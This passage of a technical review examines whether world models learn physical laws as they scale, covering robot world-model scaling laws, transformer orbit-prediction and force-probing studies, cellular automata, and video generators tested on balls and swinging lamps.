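- Giving the model only clean, real frames as context during training, instead of frames with added noise, raised it to 944. A model trained on clean frames never learns to cope with its own mistakes.
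- Predicting pixels instead of a compressed representation raised it to at least 961.

The team made each comparison at a single size, so it is unclear whether these choices affect A, α or E. The large gap could shrink as models grow, as those between many language architectures did, or it could be permanent.

How close a model seems to its floor also depends on what is measured. When Hu and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model on more distinct hours of play with the same compute, image quality soon stopped improving, but the cars continued to follow the players' commands more faithfully. Measuring only image quality would have hidden this benefit of the extra data.

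The finished model still had faults, and the team traces several of them to the data. For example, a ball that nobody touches for a while tends to start rolling towards a goal. The bots rarely let the ball rest, so the training clips contain few examples of a still ball.

### A scaling law for robot world models

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) is a much more detailed scaling study. It scales up the kind of model that LeCun had proposed as an alternative to simply scaling up existing systems. V-JEPA 2.1, an encoder whose weights stay fixed, converts camera images into features. A transformer then predicts the next features from the earlier ones and the robot's actions. The team trained eight sizes of this predictor, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot.

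In the main test, a model received one starting observation and the robot's recorded actions, then produced a nine-step rollout. The error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual features. The researchers measured this error on DROID, which contains recordings of a real robot arm, and on RoboCasa, which contains simulated kitchens. They describe both tests as out-of-distribution because the scenes were new, but the training data included the same robots, so these tests are milder than predicting the motion of a ball thrown faster than any in training.

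The team fitted four formulas to the models of up to 2 billion parameters and checked which best predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. The winner was a second-order power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

Under the ordinary law, a graph of ln(L − E) against ln C is a straight line, while under the second-order law it is a parabola, because the exponent changes with compute. On DROID, the second-order law's predictions of the larger models' errors were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for the ordinary law. On RoboCasa, the figures were 0.0014 and 0.0037. These differences are small relative to the errors themselves, which were roughly 0.2, so scale had predictable effects within this range.

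### The same error with two different floors

The two laws fit the smaller models about equally well in the middle of the range, but their predictions differ at larger compute. For DROID, the ordinary law has an error floor of E = 0.182, with A = 108.8 and α = −0.151. At 10²² FLOPs, the error above the floor is 108.8 × 10^(−0.151 × 22), or about 0.052, which gives a total error of 0.234.

The second-order law has E = 0.218, A = 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. The natural logarithm of 10²² is 50.66, so the exponent is 1.91 − 0.02308 × 50.66, or about 0.741. The part above the floor is then 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 10^(0.741 × 22), or about 0.016, and the total is again 0.234. (The exponent is positive, but the error still falls, because the exponent shrinks as compute grows.)

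| DROID | Ordinary law | Second-order law |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.182 | 0.218 |
| Error at 10²² FLOPs | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Error at 10²³ FLOPs | 0.219 | 0.223 |
| Error at 10²⁴ FLOPs | 0.208 | 0.219 |
| Most that extra compute could remove from the error at 10²² | 22% | 7% |

The exact match at 10²² is partly luck, because the published parameters are rounded. An α that rounds to 1.91 could be anywhere from 1.905 to 1.915, and this alone moves the second-order result between about 0.230 and 0.238. The difference between the floors matters much more, because it means that further scaling would still help a fair amount under the ordinary law but very little under the second-order law.

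The two laws differ even more on RoboCasa. Both give an error of about 0.20 at 10²² FLOPs, but the ordinary law has a floor of 0.075, so extra compute could remove more than 60% of the error. The second-order law has a floor of 0.171, which leaves about 16% to remove.

The second-order law made better predictions for the larger models, which favours it and its higher floors. Zholus and colleagues note that another formula, which allows one smooth bend in the line, also did well and has similar floors. They conclude that the models are close to saturation with their current training and data.

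The floor is still less certain than that agreement suggests. The fourth formula, which treats model size and data separately, has a floor of only 0.098 on DROID. It predicted the larger DROID models better than the ordinary law did, with an average error of 0.0014, but it was the least accurate formula on RoboCasa. The second-order law also can't be right at every scale, because with the printed DROID parameters, error would rise with compute below about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The law describes the range that the team tested, and the floor lies outside it.

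The ordinary law's curve for DROID drops below the second-order floor at about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs. The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² FLOPs, so a run a few times larger would be a useful test of that floor.

Even a well-measured floor would not show that the architecture caused it. Zholus and colleagues blame repeated training on a fixed collection of recordings and expect further progress to require more varied data. That would fit Bryant and Liu's formula, in which a shortage of distinct examples creates a plateau above the true floor. However, an appendix describes the same runs as single passes through the data, which would weaken this explanation. The design may also contribute. The predictor produces only one answer, so some error must remain whenever similar scenes can develop in different ways.

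### Training on longer rollouts

A planning test gave the clearest sign that something other than scale was limiting the models. A simulated robot arm had to reach a position behind a kitchen appliance, and the planner received only an image of the final state. It searched for actions whose predicted result matched that image. With the original training, larger models were not reliably better, and the 300-million-parameter model often beat the 1-billion-parameter one.

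Zholus and colleagues suspected a mismatch between training and use, because planning around an obstacle requires accurate predictions many steps ahead and the models had been trained only on two-step rollouts. They took partly trained models and used ten-step rollouts for the last phase of training. Success on the obstacle task then improved clearly with compute, rising sharply from around 10²¹ FLOPs and levelling off around 10²².

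The new training also changed the scaling law, even though the network and the collection of recordings stayed the same. Each training step of the 8-billion-parameter model took about 3.3 times as much compute, so the method was inefficient for small models. But beyond about 10²¹ FLOPs, it gave substantially lower prediction errors for the same total compute, and the fitted floor fell on both DROID and RoboCasa.

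This is good evidence that an error floor can come from the training method rather than the task. It doesn't isolate the effect of longer rollouts, because the team also increased the image resolution. It also isn't evidence for a new architecture in the strict sense, since the main change was to the training objective. Fitted floors are very uncertain, so the lower errors measured at high compute are more convincing than the lower value of E.

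### Abilities that appear late

Prediction error fell smoothly as compute increased, but planning abilities appeared at different amounts of compute. Models could move the arm to a target position from about 10²⁰ FLOPs, and could do so while holding an object from about 3 × 10²⁰. Pushing an object took much more compute. With the ten-step training, no model succeeded at it until around 10²² FLOPs, after which models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all began to succeed.

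The pushing task was hard because the arm started and finished in the same position. The starting and goal images differed only in where the object was, so a plan could succeed only if the model predicted that touching the object would move it. But the scoring was generous, since any movement of the object towards the target counted as success.

This result supports the view that scale is the bottleneck. A researcher with a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs would have seen zero success at every model size and might have concluded that the design could not represent pushing. Training with ten times more compute showed that it could. Zholus and colleagues infer that the threshold depends on compute regardless of model size, but only the three largest models received that much compute, so the experiment can't separate the effect of compute from that of model size. They also report pushing results only for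 models with the improved training, so the experiment shows the combined effect of scale and a changed objective.

Larger models did better on a real robot too. As model size increased from 4 to 8 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 60% to 67% for grasping an object, from 30% to 50% for lifting one, and from 21% to 27% for picking one up and placing it elsewhere. However, a score for partial progress on that last task fell from 49% to 42%.

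### An encoder that prevented scaling

The team could not have found these scaling laws with its first encoder, V-JEPA 2. Predictors trained on that encoder's features often collapsed beyond a certain size, and adding data made training unstable or even caused it to diverge. With V-JEPA 2.1, the predictors improved steadily up to 8 billion parameters.

The older encoder, V-JEPA 2, may understand video about as well as its successor. In published tests, they scored almost the same at recognising actions (77.3% for V-JEPA 2 and 77.7% for its successor). V-JEPA 2 did better on IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can recognise physically impossible events, scoring 66.0% against 58.8%. The newer encoder did much better on tasks that need fine spatial detail. It scored 47.9 against 24.4 at labelling each part of an image, and its depth estimates had less than half the error.

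Zholus and colleagues therefore suggest that detailed spatial features matter more for scaling a robot's world model than features associated with physical understanding. They acknowledge that this was not a controlled comparison. The V-JEPA 2.1 encoder had about 2 billion parameters and the V-JEPA 2 encoder had 1 billion, and their training also differed, so some of the benefit may come from the encoder's larger size. But if the team had tested only V-JEPA 2, it might well have reported that predictors of this kind do not scale.

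## Input encoding and context length: the planetary orbit experiments

The robot experiments suggested that a poor encoder can stop a model from scaling, but the two encoders differed in too many ways to show why. Planetary orbits allow cleaner experiments, because physicists know the law behind them exactly and a simulator can supply as much data as anyone wants. There are also two quite different ways to predict an orbit. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and anyone who knows the ellipse can work out where the planet will go next. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force:

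F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' x and y coordinates at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each axis, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. The transformer had 109 million parameters, roughly as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It was trained to predict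 the next token on a dataset of 20 billion tokens.

Its forecasts were very accurate. On solar systems outside its training data, its squared error 100 steps ahead was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stopped moving.

The team then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small new dataset, to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and the network predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated two-body systems, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)),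 and three did not include distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that looked up the most similar labelled examples, using the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law for all five samples, so the labels contained enough information to recover it.

Vafa and colleagues read a little too much into the formulas when they conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so it could also produce five different ones from predictions that follow no law at all. The evidence that the network failed to learn the force from these labels is much stronger.

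### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's state, and a network could fail on it for some incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It measures how the network generalises from a few examples, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's internal activations.

Their simplest case is an agent that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The network sees only the moves: left, right or stay. The sequences "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The test has four steps:

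1. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 move sequences with the labels of their final positions.
3. Record its predicted labels for other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A network that generalises by position should give "right, stay" and "right, right, left" the same label every time. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The probe scores both because a network that gave every sequence the same label would meet the first requirement but not the second. In the results below, a score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 means the network did no better than an uninformative model.

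| Network | Treats the same position alike | Tells different positions apart |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Before fine-tuning, the top prediction of all five networks was always a legal move, so a test of legality could not have separated them. The transformer came last on both scores. The other four carry forward a memory of fixed size, which suits tracking a single position. This result is some evidence that architecture matters, and it reverses the ranking from Kaplan's language experiments, where LSTMs did worse than transformers.

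For orbits, the state is a list of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the experiments used simple linear functions of the state instead of random labels. After 100 rounds of fine-tuning, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones. Pretraining on systems of just two bodies with similar masses did not help.

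The team also tested networks on Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white tiles on an 8-by-8 board. The networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same legal moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Vafa and colleagues suggest that training on the next token encourages this confusion, since a network can often predict legal moves correctly without representing the whole board.

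Their own transfer tests make the Othello result look less negative. They trained transformers to predict which colour had more tiles on the board. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught the network a lot about the board, even though its probe scores were no better than those of the untrained network. The probe may therefore miss partial knowledge that is useful.

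Large language models also did badly in a much smaller test. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the strength of the force at ten positions in each list, and asked for the strength at the other 440. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though the masses within each system were constant, so a model only had to guess an inverse-square law and find one constant. All three models date from 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones.

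### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure by changing the encoding of positions, the noise in the training data and the context length. The encoding and context length are part of the architecture in the strict sense, while the noise is part of the training procedure.

The trouble with the encoding is that it discards nearness. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, only 0.014 AU apart, but the network begins with an unrelated list of 768 random numbers for each. It has to discover from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to look for the x and y coordinates in the lists that Vafa's network had learned, and got an R² of 0.86 for both. (A perfect map would score 1.)

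On an axis 100 AU long, an R² of 0.86 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A network cannot compute an inverse-square force from distances that are so far off. However, Vafa's network predicted positions far more accurately than that, so it must have told bins apart in some way that a linear probe of its inputs misses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly. The poor linear map could plausibly have caused the failure, but they have not shown that it did.

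To find out what makes a good map, they trained small transformers on simple sine waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The quality of the map followed a scaling law:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33)

To keep the quality constant as V increases, D^1.15 has to grow as fast as V^1.33, so D has to grow as V^(1.33/1.15), or about V^1.16. Ten times as many bins therefore require about 14 times as much data, but they also make predictions more precise. With 128 bins on Vafa's axis, each would be 0.78 AU wide, and the Earth's whole orbit would fit into a few of them.

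Liu and colleagues fitted the law to at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, and it fails badly at larger sizes. Under the law, more data always improves the map, which would support the scale view. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a 1 − R² of about 0.0000001, an almost perfect map, but the measured value was 0.14. In further sine-wave tests with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, the benefit of extra data shrank markedly. Making the lists longer than about eight numbers hardly helped, but cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. For this one fault, changing the encoding worked much better than adding data or width.

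### Noise in the training context

Vafa and colleagues also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that errors build up over a rollout when a network predicts coordinates directly. Bins limit this buildup by rounding every prediction to one of a fixed set of values.

They tested this on a simpler set of orbits, in which one planet circles a sun fixed at the origin. Each orbit had 100 positions, and the network received the first 50 and generated the rest as a rollout. With ordinary training, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. They then added random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the network had to learn to recover from imperfect inputs. The best rollouts came from noise with a standard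 deviation of 0.1, which is large for orbits whose average radius was between about 0.5 and 2. More noise obscured the signal.

When the noise level for direct coordinates and the number of bins were both tuned, direct coordinates beat bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, direct coordinates could lose to bins when there was a lot of data, as was the case for Vafa and colleagues. The training recipe was at fault, but someone could easily have concluded from that comparison that continuous inputs don't scale. The *Rocket League* team found a similar effect in video, where training on clean frames made the generated clips far worse.

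### Two past positions or a hundred

Better encoding and noisy contexts gave accurate orbits, but the networks did not represent force precisely until the context length changed.

Newton's law makes the distant past unnecessary. If a planet's last two positions are r(t − Δt) and r(t), and a is its current acceleration, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. For example, a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. A straight line would next take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the last term adds (−0.04, 0) and the predicted position is (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true orbit to three decimal places. A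 network given only two positions needs something equivalent to a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the planet's path and extend it, without computing a force.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and found that longer contexts made them steadily more Keplerian. With a context of two positions, a linear probe on the networks' activations recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, and the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

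The long-context networks also predicted the orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues say this is because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise, while calculating a force from two points does not. Anyone choosing between the networks by prediction error, as the scaling studies do, would have picked the ones that fit ellipses.

This result weakens the hope that a model will arrive at the underlying law if its error keeps falling, because on these data the better predictor matched Newton's law less closely. It also gives only mixed support to a new design, since the shorter context that produced a precise representation of force made the forecasts worse. Whether the short-context network is the better world model depends on how it will be used. An ellipse describes the orbit of an undisturbed planet exactly, but that description no longer holds if a spacecraft fires its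 engine or a second star comes close.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with such unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. A fair test would give both networks an orbit with a sudden push in the middle. Two steps after the push, the short-context network's input would contain only new positions, while the long-context network's input would still include dozens of positions from the old ellipse.

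### How much the repair depended on knowing the answer

Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. They also knew to probe for force, which they acknowledge as a limitation, noting that a system for discovering unknown laws would have to find the right quantities by itself. Still, the assumption behind a short context, that the near future depends mostly on the recent past, is a much weaker hint than Newton's equation and holds for many physical systems.

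Their simplification of the task matters more. In their data the sun's mass is the same in every system, so the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. In Vafa's data the star's mass varies from 0.5 to 5 times that of our sun. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, but a network also needs the star's mass to calculate the acceleration. It would need at least three positions to measure how the velocity changes and infer the mass. A window of two would also cut off the token at the start of each of Vafa's sequences that shows whether the time step is a week or six months. The published fix therefore could not work on the original problem, though a slightly longer window might.

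The two teams also measured success differently. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to output forces from a few examples, while Liu and colleagues asked whether a linear probe could read force from its activations. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, illustrate this with a standard control task in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. They planned the cart's movements with a perfect simulator, then added noise to the simulator's predictions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, because the encoding had not changed, but the cart did worse and worse. Liu and colleagues did not run the usual check, which is to alter the activations and see whether the predicted orbit changes accordingly.

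*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) avoids the problem by testing only behaviour. Video models generate footage of a hanging lamp whose support moves, and a model counts as having learned a law if the lamp's response obeys it in unseen cases. After training only on rendered lamps, the video generator Wan made the lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation of motion. A behavioural test of this kind cannot distinguish a Keplerian network from a Newtonian one if it uses only undisturbed orbits.

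The lay summary of the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* claims more than the experiments show. It states that the key is "not providing more data or larger models", and the abstract adds that without the right inductive biases it is "impossible to learn" the law. The tests of data and width concerned the map of positions, and they partly support the first claim there. The result about force comes from varying the context length, so it does not show what a larger network or more varied data would do.

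In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), lead author Ziming Liu takes a softer position, arguing that several world models can fit the same data equally well, just as people can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. Liu's first suggestion for getting Newton's law is to change the data by training on more diverse tasks, including chaotic motion, for which fitting ellipses fails. Liu also warns against hard limits on context length, because a video model needs a long memory to keep a scene consistent, and suggests making only some parts of the transformer focus on the recent past.

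### Later tests of encoding and locality

In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), Guo and Liu (the same Ziming Liu) tried similar ideas on cellular automata, which are grids of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black, and there are 262,144 possible rules of this kind. A network took eight frames produced by an unfamiliar rule as input and predicted the next eight. A rollout counted as correct only if all 512 predicted cells were right, so even if 99.9% of cells were correct and errors were independent, about 40% of rollouts would fail.

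Larger transformers were not reliably better:

| Parameters | Correct rollouts on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|
| 0.17 million | 26% |
| 0.93 million | 86% |
| 2.9 million | 37% |
| 6.6 million | 53% |

Guo and Liu had predicted that accuracy would rise with width, so this surprised them too. They then gave each cell's token the colours of the cell and its neighbours in the previous frame. This added only 704 parameters to the smallest transformer and raised its score from 26% to 99.9%. The network still had access to all eight frames, so the change supplied locality in time without shortening the memory.

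The way positions were encoded also mattered. A small transformer applying one known rule, the Game of Life, completed only 39% of rollouts when the cells were numbered in a single long line, which is a common scheme. Nearly all its errors were at the edges of the grid. Encoding rows and columns separately raised this to 100%. But a transformer that learned its own position encoding also reached 100%, so training can sometimes recover information about which cells are close together when the designers leave it out. Guo and Liu conclude that "structure buys reliability, not capability", which seems a fair summary of their results. The larger transformers scored low partly because individual training runs got stuck, and all the networks were tiny by commercial standards. The designers also knew exactly which cells each rule depends on.

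In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to planetary orbits and kept the 7,000 bins and long context that Liu and colleagues had removed. They also varied the masses. Some versions of their transformer predicted positions relative to the star, and some had an extra training objective. They measured how accurately each version continued an orbit. They also fine-tuned each version on 25 force labels per orbit and compared the direction of its predicted forces with the true direction. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the directions are unrelated on average.

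| Version | Squared position error (AU²) | Force direction |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Absolute positions, also trained to predict angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative positions, also trained on how its representation changes over time | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Relative positions, with a module for the geometry between bodies | 0.06 | 0.25 |

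The version with the most accurate orbits had the worst force directions in the table, so here too, predicting better did not mean learning more about force. Training on force labels from the start did not help either, since that version scored only 0.28 after fine-tuning. The best version reached 0.54 with the bins and the long context still in place, so neither prevents a model from learning something about force, although that score is still far from Newton's law.

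The force results come from a single pretraining run of each version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The position errors are averages over three runs, but the plain version's errors varied so much between runs that its average is unreliable.

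## Whether video models learn laws of motion or copy familiar cases

The orbit experiments gave networks the planets' coordinates, but a video model first has to find the moving objects in the pixels. It might then predict their motion by applying a law, or by copying what happened in the most similar training clip. Both methods give similar predictions in familiar conditions, so telling them apart requires tests in conditions missing from the training clips. Two such studies, one of balls and one of hanging lamps, reached nearly opposite conclusions.

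### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, simulated coloured balls in a two-dimensional world 10 units wide. They trained separate models on three kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, and a ball launched horizontally and falling under gravity. The models were diffusion transformers like Sora. The team trained them from scratch, except for the network that compresses the video, so that footage from earlier training could not influence the results. Each model received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip, which are enough to work out a ball's velocity, and generated the rest.

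The balls in the training clips had radii between 0.7 and 1.5 and speeds between 1 and 4. The out-of-distribution clips used smaller or larger balls, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, or both. Software located each ball in the generated frames, calculated its velocity and averaged the absolute difference from the true velocity.

For constant-speed motion in familiar conditions, the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model (22.5 million parameters) trained on 30,000 clips to 0.012 for a model of 310 million parameters trained on 3 million clips. The software's own error on correct clips was 0.010, so the larger model had almost no room to improve. In unfamiliar conditions, that model had an error of 0.427. A ball that should move at 5 but slows to 4, the fastest training speed, would have an error of 1. More data did not reliably reduce the error in unfamiliar conditions. A model of 89.5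 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips. Larger models did not consistently do better either, and the results for collisions and falling balls were similar.

The compression network did not cause the models' errors. Compressing and decompressing correct clips of constant-speed motion raised the error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105.

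### A hundred times more clips of the same kind

The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, states that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling". The paper makes the weaker claim that scaling alone is insufficient. Whether this weaker claim follows depends on what the team scaled.

The experiments increased the number of clips 100-fold and parameters about 14-fold. They also included a model with 456 million parameters, but only on constant-speed motion. They did not widen the range of speeds or mix in other kinds of motion. The models trained for 100,000 steps, and a run three times as long performed about the same.

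The extra clips therefore covered the same range more finely. Apart from the starting position, clips of constant-speed motion differ only in the ball's radius and speed. An even grid of 30,000 combinations would contain about 173 different speeds, less than 0.02 apart. With 3 million, the speeds would be less than 0.002 apart, but neither set would include a ball moving at 5.

The result is strong evidence that training this design on more examples from a narrow range is not enough to make it extrapolate. It is much weaker evidence about the kind of scaling OpenAI has in mind, in which a larger collection also contains more kinds of motion and the models have billions of parameters.

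The experiment also could not show whether a different design would do better, because every model had the same one. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested a different design with the same simulator. Its much smaller network has a built-in rule for updating positions and velocities. Between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, the network's error rose less than one-twentieth as much as a standard video model's. So the clips contain enough information for a learner with suitable built-in assumptions to learn the laws of motion, at least in very simple scenes.

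### Signs of copying

To find out what their models were doing instead of applying a law, Kang and colleagues also trained one on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, then showed it slower balls. The generated balls tended to speed up towards the training range. A second model was also trained on mirror images of the clips, in which the balls moved left. It sometimes made a slow ball turn round immediately after the three given frames. According to the team, the model treated a training clip of a ball moving the other way as the closest match. They call this case-based generalisation, meaning that a model imitates a similar example rather than applying a general rule.

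The team also used mirror images by default in other experiments, so balls moving in the wrong direction may have inflated the main out-of-distribution error. For example, if a ball should move right at a speed of 0.5 but moves left at 1, the velocity error is 1.5.

Other tests left a gap in the middle of the training range. When the training speeds were 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the model shifted the speeds of medium-speed balls towards one range or the other. With a narrower gap, it got most of the missing speeds right. For collisions, it did well on pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on pairs outside them. This is weaker evidence of copying than the reversals, because a network that fits a smooth curve through its data would also do well between the examples and go wrong beyond them.

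To find out which features determine the closest match, the team trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then had it continue clips that began with blue balls or red squares. In all 1,400 tests the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so a blue ball became a blue square. In the training clips, red objects were always balls, blue objects were always squares, and no object changed shape. These patterns conflicted in the tests, and the model followed the link between colour and shape. Similar tests with other pairs of features showed that the model prioritised colour, then size, then velocity, then shape.

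This order is not a fixed hierarchy. When the team used continuous ranges of size and speed instead of two extreme values, the model usually kept both as they were. The order may reflect how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball changes nearly all its pixels, while turning it into a square changes only the edges. The team tested this explanation with blue balls and red rings, where a change of shape also affects many pixels, and the red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. If the explanation is right, the training objective is partly responsible, because it penalises errors in the picture whether or not they matter for the motion.

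### New combinations of familiar objects

Scale helped much more with combinatorial generalisation. Kang and colleagues tested this with scenes in which a red ball and four other types of object fall and hit each other. The four types were chosen from eight, which gives 70 combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 combinations, with 100,000 clips of each, and kept the other 10 for testing. Ten people watched the generated videos and marked those that seemed to break physical laws.

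| Parameters | Combinations in training | Abnormal clips, familiar combinations | Abnormal clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The total number of clips grew with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of volume from that of variety. Variety is the more likely cause, because 100,000 clips per combination were already enough for familiar scenes and all the models trained for the same number of steps. Model size also mattered, since the larger model produced fewer than half as many abnormal clips in new combinations. The judges went by first impressions, so they would have missed a ball that accelerated slightly too slowly.

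The models could also combine simpler events. One training set contained clips of a moving square beside a stationary ball, and clips of a ball bouncing off a wall beside a stationary square. The model correctly generated both objects moving at once. It was less reliable when an object had never appeared in the relevant kind of event. For example, if no training clip showed the red ball bouncing off the wall, the ball sometimes vanished after a collision.

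### A lamp in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026) reports a much more favourable result. The team adapted six pretrained video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They kept the original networks fixed and trained small add-ons on 5,206 simulated clips, using the generators' standard training objective with no term for physics. Each generator received the first frame and the motion of the ceiling, which was given both as a video with the lamp hidden and as a list of numbers. Before this training, none of the six produced a normal swing.

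The true motion follows the equation

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

Here θ is the lamp's angle from the vertical, θ′ and θ″ are its angular velocity and acceleration, u″ is the ceiling's sideways acceleration, L is the effective length of the pendulum, and ζ is the damping, which was very small. The natural frequency ω satisfies ω² = g/L. The team tested three consequences of this equation and of the rod's rigidity, each harder to see in the training clips than the one before.

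For small swings, sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and the equation describes a linear pendulum. A 1-metre lamp then takes about 2 seconds to swing back and forth. If the ceiling moves much more slowly than that, the lamp follows it. If the ceiling moves at the lamp's own rate, the swings build up, which is called resonance. If the ceiling moves much faster, the lamp almost stays in place. All six generators reproduced this pattern, and their responses at resonance were within about 6% of the correct value.

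A lamp on a rigid rod of length D has to move along a circular arc. It rises by D − √(D² − x²) when it is a sideways distance x from its lowest point. For a 1-metre rod and a sideways distance of half a metre, the rise is about 13 centimetres. The ceiling moves only sideways, so the input doesn't include how far the lamp should rise. Five of the generators kept the lamp close to the arc, and only SANA-Video 2.0 did not.

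**The longer period of large swings.** Because sin θ is smaller than θ, gravity pulls a lamp back less strongly at large angles than the linear approximation implies. The period T therefore grows with the largest angle θ₀, measured in radians:

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

For a 1-metre lamp, the period rises from about 2.01 seconds for tiny swings to 2.15 seconds for swings of 60 degrees. The same five generators reproduced this effect when they were first given 2 seconds of correct motion.

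The effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training clips, compared with 5.8% for the rise along the arc. Squaring makes the share look smaller, since the effect is about 9% of the swing's size before squaring. But most of the effect came from the 1% of two-second windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees.

The generators might have copied the period from the 2 seconds they had seen. To check, the team replaced those 2 seconds with motion that ended in the same frame but came from a linear pendulum, whose period doesn't depend on the angle. The generated swings still took longer at large angles, and the effect shrank only modestly. The team also changed the ceiling's motion halfway through some clips, for instance by stopping it. The best generator, Wan 2.2, accurately followed 60 of 63 such changes, although no training clip contained one.

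### Knowing the law but not the state

The results changed when the generators saw only a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, from which it should start to fall. HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Helios left it hanging there in every test, although HunyuanVideo had ranked second to Wan in overall accuracy. The remaining generators, apart from Wan, rarely got the period right at large angles, and some shrank the swing. Only Wan made the period grow correctly with the angle, and it did so for three of four random seeds.

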